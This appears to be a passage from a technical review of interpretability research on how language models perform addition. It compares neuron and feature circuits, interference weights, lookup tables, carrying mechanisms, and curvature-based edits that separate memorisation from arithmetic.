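Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller than neuron circuits at the same level of performance. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which are not a privileged basis, instead of neurons. Neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of those coordinates, and the new ranking method closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders. Neurons were also competitive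 with autoencoder features in experiments with Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Equal size doesn't make the units equally easy to understand. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found among Haiku's features. But on a task about opposites in several languages, Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that represented "opposite" across the languages, whereas Haiku has features that do.

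The comparison also used autoencoders, not the cross-layer transcoders of the Haiku study. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features scored clearly better than neurons on interpretability and on how completely a graph explains the output. Arora and colleagues object that this test selected neurons by the size of their activations, not by their effect on the answer. The objection is reasonable, because a large activation may have little effect on the answer, but no one has yet run the direct comparison that would settle it.

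Arora and colleagues' results on addition match Haiku more closely. They scored neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by their contribution to the five highest logits, for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then measured how well each neuron's score identifies a property of the sum, using the probability that a random sum with the property gets a higher score than a random sum without it. Chance is 0.5, and a value near 0 is as informative as one near 1.

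| Property of the sum | Neurons found |
|---|---|
| Last digit | at least one for each digit, all at 0.93 or higher |
| Odd or even | one |
| Divisible by 5 | one, in the last layer |
| Remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 | none; values between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Tens digit | several for most digits, with noisier patterns |

There are no neurons for 3, 7 and 9, which is a useful control because a method that finds patterns by accident should find those too. The neurons for the tens digit may instead respond to the approximate size of the sum, as in Haiku.

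These scores have the same weakness as Nikankin and colleagues' result labels. They show that a neuron's contribution depends on the last digit, but not that its activation does.

The automatic descriptions of these neurons rarely mention sums, but some suggest that the different uses are related. One neuron that contributes on sums ending in 7 is also active on years ending in 7 in texts about American presidents. Another contributes on sums with 6 in the tens place, and its description mentions Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s. Such neurons may have a single function, representing certain digits wherever they occur. A connection is harder to see for the neuron whose description is "and" before lists.

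Learned features can be polysemantic too. One of the features that Ameisen and colleagues used to explain a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan is more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. Both methods also rely on groups. Ameisen and colleagues combine related features by hand before they draw a simplified graph, and Arora and colleagues say better ways of grouping neurons are a main need. One reason to expect this for addition is that, in the toy networks, only groups of neurons respond cleanly to the sum.

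### Interference between weights and answers

Choosing better units would not remove every difficulty with output templates. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are features and tokens, so the output vectors of even perfectly clean features will overlap with the unembedding vectors of some tokens.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured the consequences in a one-layer transformer with about 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on English text and code, then trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace its MLP. They calculated the direct weight between every pair of units that can affect each other, such as a feature and a token's logit. These roughly 331 million virtual weights are products of the model's matrices. A virtual weight from a feature to a logit is one entry in that feature's output template.

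The first example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model has to predict the final "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from the token "IN" is to the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is large because the model has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, which makes it an example of superposition interference in a trained language model.

The same prediction also contains the useful kind of interference. The direct path from the current token and its position boosts "Mrs" most, attention boosts "ely" most, and the MLP boosts "ATION" most. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, and together these contributions outweigh the one for "utions".

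Turner and colleagues use two measures to tell such weights apart. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the output probabilities, and helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises on average when they remove the weight. If a weight adds a to the logit of one token that has probability p, its effectiveness on that prompt is approximately

½ p(1 − p) a²

With a = 0.5, this is about 0.026 if the token's probability is 30%, but about 0.0000001 if it is one in a million. The same template entry can therefore matter far more on one prompt than on another. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". It was also harmful, because it moved probability to a token that was never correct.

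Large weights are sometimes helpful, as in one feature for Chinese text whose largest weights are on tokens that begin Chinese characters. Another feature responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights favour Arabic script and are ineffective or harmful. Across the whole model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss more. The remaining 15% still comes to about 50 million weights, far more than the model's parameter count. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights were helpful on average, so deleting interference does not by itself leave a network that a person could understand.

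The tiny model was not trained to add, and its size and single layer make it hard to compare directly with Llama-3-8B. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about interpreting a neuron from the list of numbers it raises most. Neuron 10226 in Llama-3-8B, for example, fires for small operands but raises the score of 922. Later layers may use its output, as Nikankin and colleagues suggest, but such entries could also be interference. On "7 + 6 =", 922 has almost no chance of being the answer, so raising its score a little would do no harm and training would be unlikely to correct it.

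One remedy is to limit the comparison to situations that occur in practice. Ameisen and colleagues found many meaningless connections among the virtual weights of their 18-layer model, but most connections made sense once they kept only the features active on two-digit additions. A neuron's template can be limited in the same way, by comparing only its entries for plausible answers, such as 12, 13 and 14 for "7 + 6 =", on prompts where the neuron fires.

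## Memorisation, lookup and computation

A neuron that contributes to many different sums seems a poor place to store the answer to any one of them. Whether it follows that a model built from such neurons computes its sums and has not memorised them depends on what "compute" and "memorise" mean. At least four different mechanisms could produce the right answer to a sum such as 47 + 28 = 75.

### Four mechanisms

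A model with stored answers holds a table T with a separate entry T(a, b) for each pair of operands. The entries are independent, so changing T(47, 28) would not change the answer to any other sum. For operands from 0 to 99, T needs 10,000 entries, or 5,050 if one entry serves both 47 + 28 and 28 + 47.

A lookup table over parts of the problem has entries for pieces that recur in many sums. Two-digit addition needs one table U for the units and another, V, for the tens:

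U(7, 8) = 5, carry 1

V(4, 2, carry 1) = 7

U has 100 entries, and V has 200 because the carry can be 0 or 1. Together, these 300 entries replace 10,000. The model still has to memorise each entry, but changing U(7, 8) would now alter the answers to 100 different sums.

A model that combines partial rules adds up their scores for every candidate answer. Heuristic neurons contribute to these scores through their output templates. Each rule applies to many sums and favours many answers. For 47 + 28, one rule might favour odd results, another multiples of 5 and a third results from 70 to 79, and only 75 fits all three.

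A step-by-step algorithm applies the same sequence of operations to every pair of numbers in its range, with later operations using the results of earlier ones. To add 47 and 28, for example, column addition first adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, and then adds the carried 1 to 4 and 2.

The definitions overlap. Someone who does column addition usually knows the single-digit sums by heart, so each step of the algorithm uses a memorised table of sums for parts of the problem. A group of neurons could also carry out one step by combining partial rules. And a model could remember the answer to 50 + 50 but work out 47 + 28.

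In their pure forms, the mechanisms lead to different expectations:

| Mechanism | Sums that share a neuron | Effect of ablating a few neurons | Typical errors | Pairs absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | No arithmetical pattern | Scattered sums fail | Mostly on rare sums, at no regular distance from the answer | Wrong, except by luck |
| Table over parts | Same digits in one place | Those sums get one digit wrong | One wrong digit | Right if every part occurred in training |
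| Partial rules | A common property | The right answer's lead shrinks | Numbers that satisfy most of the rules | Right where enough rules apply |
| Step-by-step algorithm | All need the same step | The step fails wherever a sum needs it | A slip in one step, such as a missed carry | Right within the range the steps cover |

Errors are the weakest of the four guides to how a model adds, because different methods can produce the same error. A wrong tens digit could come from a wrong entry in a lookup table, an imprecise rule about the size of the sum, or a mistake in one step of a calculation. Errors can still provide some evidence. GPT-J's answers are often wrong by exactly 10, which would be unlikely if the model had stored each answer separately.

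### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter for small sums

There are only 100 ordered pairs of single-digit numbers, and their sums take 19 values, from 0 to 18. The training text of any large language model probably contains all 100 sums, most of them many times. Each of the four mechanisms should produce a perfect score on them.

An 8-billion-parameter model has enough room to memorise every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 pairs and 199 possible answers. Each answer takes about 7.6 bits to store, so the whole table needs about 76,000 bits, or less than 10 kilobytes. The model's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. A single MLP layer of Llama-3-8B has about 14,000 neurons, more than one for every pair. This capacity doesn't make it likely that the model stores such a table.

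A model that correctly adds pairs of numbers held back at random from its training must be doing more than recalling stored answers. This is hard to test in a pretrained model, because small numbers appear together in exercises, scores and price lists, and the training text is often not public. Researchers who train their own models can hold pairs back, as Nanda and colleagues did with their network trained on modular addition.

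Accuracy on held-out sums does not rule out a table over parts. Each ordered pair of units digits occurs in 100 of the 10,000 two-digit sums. If a model trains on a random 30% of the sums, the chance that none of them has units digits 7 and 8, in that order, is 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶. The training data will almost certainly cover every entry of the units table U, and the held-out sums only combine those entries in new ways. A more demanding test would withhold all 200 sums with units digits 7 and 8, in either order, and then ask for 47 + 28. A table over parts would have no entry for 7 + 8, but a model that places digits on a circle could learn the positions of 7 and 8 from other sums and still get the units digit right.

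### From shared templates to "not memorisation"

The argument that shared neurons exclude memorisation has four premises:

1. The neurons that matter for one sum also matter for many others.
2. The sums that share a neuron have an arithmetical property in common, and the neuron's output template favours answers that fit it.
3. A model with a separate stored answer for each sum would not have such neurons.
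4. A model without separate stored answers computes its sums.

There is good evidence that different pairs of operands share neurons. Nikankin and colleagues needed 3,200 neurons in the later layers of Llama-3-8B to account for its sums with operands from 0 to 300. There are 90,601 such pairs, about 28 for every neuron, so the pairs cannot each have their own neuron.

A neuron may hold a small table of memorised answers. Suppose that each of 400 neurons fires on ten single-digit pairs picked at random, and that its template adds one point to each answer found among those pairs. On 7 + 6, about 40 neurons fire, and they all raise 13, giving it about 40 points. The next-highest score usually goes to 9, because more pairs add up to 9 than to any other number. Each active neuron has about a 63% chance of raising 9, so it gets about 25 points. The templates interfere constructively at 13, although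 the network contains only memorised answers. Many templates can therefore agree on the correct sum without this being evidence against memorisation. That evidence has to come from the firing patterns, which have no arithmetical meaning in this invented network.

So the second premise matters most, and it holds only approximately. Nikankin and colleagues could label a neuron with a condition even if up to 40% of the prompts that activated it most strongly broke that condition, and the neuron could have learned these exceptions one by one. The division neurons that fire mainly for two to four unrelated results look even more like small lookup tables.

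The objection to the third premise is that sharing neurons between sums may be a way of compressing a table. Because addition is extremely regular, a network that has to reproduce 10,000 answers with small weights can do so much more easily by using one neuron for all the even sums, even if training scores it only on the pairs it has seen. A compressed table would therefore have patterned neurons too.

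This objection is much weaker when the model also gets unseen pairs right. A compressed table that correctly fills in its own missing entries has captured the rule, and it is hard to say how the two would still differ. The 100 single-digit sums leave no unseen pairs, so the model's behaviour cannot show whether it uses a compressed table or a rule. One could instead train the same network on a scrambled table, which has a random answer for each pair and therefore no regularity to exploit. If the network needed far more neurons for the scrambled answers than for real sums, the difference would show how much the structure of addition reduces the number of neurons it needs.

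The last premise is false as stated, because there is an option between the two alternatives, a lookup table over parts of the numbers. The lookup features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as the one for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, seem to work like entries in such a table. The argument gives good reason to reject the idea that a model like Llama-3-8B stores a separate answer for every pair, but it doesn't show how much of what the shared neurons do is memorised.

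### A table with 60 entries

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) proposed a mechanism that closely mixes memorised entries with calculation. They trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add five-digit numbers, with one token per digit. The model trained on only 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible sums (0.018%). It still predicted the answers to new sums with low loss, so it can't have relied on stored answers.

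The model writes the highest digit first, before it has written the columns that might produce a carry. For a digit in the middle of the answer, such as the thousands, Quirke and Barez describe three pieces of information that the attention heads supply:

- the sum of the two thousands digits, ignoring any carry (10 possible last digits);
- whether the hundreds digits add up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to less (3 possibilities);
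- whether the tens digits add up to 10 or more (2 possibilities).

That makes 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations, and the MLP has supposedly memorised the right digit for each. In 54321 + 77779, the thousands digits 4 and 7 give a 1, the hundreds digits 3 and 7 give a carry, and the tens digits add up to only 9. The entry for this combination is 2, which is the thousands digit of 132,100.

Ablation supports the division of labour among the heads. On sums without carries, replacing the output of the head for the thousands sum with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. The evidence for the table is weaker. Quirke and Barez point out that the MLP is large enough to hold the entries without interference, but say they have not proven by experiment that the table exists.

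Any function with 60 possible inputs can be written as a table of 60 rows, however the network computes it, so being able to write the table also doesn't show that the MLP stores one. The MLP might instead use a rule, with a few neurons that detect a carry and shift the scores of all ten digits up by one place. Showing that it stores a table would require showing that the entries are independent, for example by changing the digit for one combination without affecting the other 59.

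The account correctly predicts a type of error. On this account, the model finds the thousands digit using only the hundreds and tens columns, so it should miss a carry that starts in the units and passes through both. In 445 + 555, the hundreds and tens columns each add up to 9, and only the units produce a carry. Following the proposed procedure by hand gives 0 for every digit, so the answer is 0 instead of 1,000. The procedure works on 45 + 55, where the carry passes through one column.

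Quirke and Barez found that the model had low loss on the simple sums and high loss on the longer cascades, even though they had added extra cascades to the training data. A second model with a different random seed and training procedure had the same weakness. This is better evidence than accuracy could be, because they predicted from their analysis of the mechanism where the model would fail, and then observed those failures.

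The weakness is due more to this small network than to digit-by-digit addition. Transformers with two or three layers can solve even 555555555 + 444444448 if they are trained on enough examples with cascading carries.

### Carrying as a separate step

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found something closer to a sequence of steps. His main models had two layers and read one digit per token. Unlike language models, they were encoders, in which every position can receive information from every other, and they produced all three digits of the answer at once. The task was three-digit addition with sums below 1,000. All six models, trained from different random starting weights, reached perfect accuracy.

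In these models, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each place and separates column sums of 10 or more from smaller ones. Attention in the second layer then determines which places need a carried 1, and the last MLP adds it. Kruthoff tested the last step by setting that MLP's output to zero. The table gives averages over the six models for the digit that a carry would change.

| Kind of sum | Example | Digit | Right | Off by exactly 1 |
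|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 | Tens | 95% | 5% |
| Carry from the units | 347 + 215 | Tens | 10% | 90% |
| Carry from the tens | 364 + 253 | Hundreds | 14% | 86% |
| Carry from the units through a 9 | 345 + 256 | Hundreds | 12% | 88% |

Without its last MLP, a model would typically answer 347 + 215 with 552 instead of 562, leaving out the carried 1. Removing the MLP causes this error in nearly all sums that need a carry and hardly affects the rest, as one would expect if the model had lost a step of its computation. If the model were recalling stored answers, there would be no reason to expect the same error across all these sums.

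Removing a single attention head from the second layer had the opposite effect. The models still added every necessary carry, but they often added one when none was needed. The tens digit was 1 too large on 69% of sums without carries, though this figure varied a lot between models. So the head seems to help determine whether a carry is needed, and the MLP adds it.

In one model, Kruthoff narrowed the last step down to about 86 of the MLP's 128 neurons, the ones that were more active on sums with carries. With these neurons removed, the model got every sum without a carry right and missed every carry. But with some other training settings, removing the whole MLP reduced accuracy on all kinds of sums, so the neurons that handle carrying can share an MLP with neurons that do other work.

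The MLP also groups sums by their result. Attention starts by adding the vectors of two digits, which gives different vectors for 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. After the final MLP, the vectors for sums with the same result were much more alike. A table of stored answers could also give many pairs the same output, so this is weaker evidence against lookup than the missing carries.

The models' steps generalise poorly to longer numbers, unlike column addition, which works the same way for three-digit and six-digit numbers. Kruthoff trained new models on three-digit sums, with room in the input for longer numbers, and they got only 10 to 15% of six-digit sums right. He acknowledges that "algorithm" is, strictly speaking, too strong a word for something that does not extend to longer numbers by itself.

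But adding 100 six-digit sums to the training data brought accuracy on six-digit sums close to perfect. The models cannot have learned a table of six-digit sums from 100 examples. Kruthoff also took a model about halfway through its training on only three-digit sums and trained it further on 500 six-digit sums. It then solved 94% of six-digit sums, with only tiny changes to its weights. He suspects that the parts needed for carrying were already there, and that continued training on short sums makes the model lose the ability to use them on longer ones. Failure on longer numbers is therefore poor evidence that a model has no algorithm for short ones.

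His evidence for pretrained models is only suggestive, as he acknowledges. He gave 1,000 four-digit sums to three fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters. Alpaca solved 33%, Llemma 87% and Zephyr 85%. He classed 64% of Llemma's mistakes and 74% of Zephyr's as carrying mistakes. In Llemma, an MLP in layer 25 changed how the vectors at one answer position were grouped, from the sum of the digits in that place to whether the place needed a carry. Removing two attention heads reduced Llemma's accuracy to 30%, but this doesn't show what the MLPs do with the information those heads bring.

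Carrying mistakes are also common in much larger models. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Depending on the model, between 62.9% and 92.4% of the errors came from misaligning the operands or failing to carry. People make the same mistakes in column addition, and no model could store the answers to all long sums. But a model can use one method for long numbers and remember the short sums, so these models may not carry when they complete "7 + 6 =".

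### Weights for recitation and weights for arithmetic

The strongest evidence for memorisation comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They looked for the weights a model uses to recite passages of its training text word for word, removed them, and found that the model also got worse at arithmetic.

Their method relies on the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance ε in a direction u raises the loss by about

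½ ε² uᵀHu

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The quantity uᵀHu is the curvature in that direction. A memorised passage tends to produce high curvature, because a slight change to the weights it depends on ruins the recitation. But each passage depends on its own directions. Suppose that one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1. Averaged over a lot of text, then, the directions that serve recitation have low curvature and those that serve many purposes have high curvature.

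The full matrix H is far too large to calculate, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It splits a weight matrix W into simple components,

W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

and estimates the curvature of each as λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ measures how strongly typical inputs point along vⱼ and λᵢ how sensitive the loss is to outputs along uᵢ. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest.

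They first checked the idea on an image classifier trained on some images with random labels, which it could only learn by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 81.6% of these images. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, though it had never been taught the true labels for these images.

The edit changed the MLPs in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept.

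| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

One of the mathematics tests consisted of two-digit additions and subtractions, with five solved examples in the prompt. The edit seems to have damaged the calculation itself. In a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original model and reached the same last line, 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. On a harder mathematics test, its score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its score on computer science questions from the same collection stayed at about 26%.

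Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the arithmetic problems, or that it may need narrowly used directions to calculate precisely. They do not claim to know which explanation is right. They mention the helix described by Kantamneni and Tegmark as an example of precise structure that could also have low average curvature.

The second explanation deserves more weight than the paper's title might suggest. The curvature estimates come from about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text, few of which are answers to sums. A component that the model used only for adding would have low average curvature even if it carried out a perfect algorithm. The edit therefore selects weights by how rarely they matter, and provides little evidence about how they work.

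Addition also requires more precision than many logic questions. A Boolean expression has only two possible values, so a model can lose some precision and still choose the right one, and a random guess is right half the time. A two-digit sum has up to 199 possible answers, and many wrong ones can score close to the right one. If the model adds with waves, a slight distortion of a long wave is enough to change its answer from 75 to 85.

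The figures are also evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, in which the model stores sums the same way it stores passages of text. One would then expect the edit to damage both about equally, unless other layers hold a larger share of the sums than of the passages. Instead, the edit almost eliminated recitation but left at least two thirds of the mathematical performance.

In their edit of the language model, Merullo and colleagues changed the two matrices that determine each neuron's activation but not the output vectors, so every neuron in the three layers kept its output template. The edit changed when the neurons fired and how strongly, which is also how a small table and a rule would differ.

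Their results for facts suggest a way to tell the two explanations apart. The edit hardly affected accuracy on the most common kinds of fact, such as the largest city of a country, but accuracy on the rarest, such as the chief executive of a company, fell by 78%. One could group two-digit sums by how often they occur in OLMo's training text, which is public, and compare how much the edit lowers accuracy in each group. If the model has stored its answers, accuracy should fall much more on rare sums than on common ones of the same difficulty, and the wrong answers should have no regular relation to the right ones. If the edit has made a rule or a wave less precise, frequency should matter less, and many of the wrong answers should be off by a round number.
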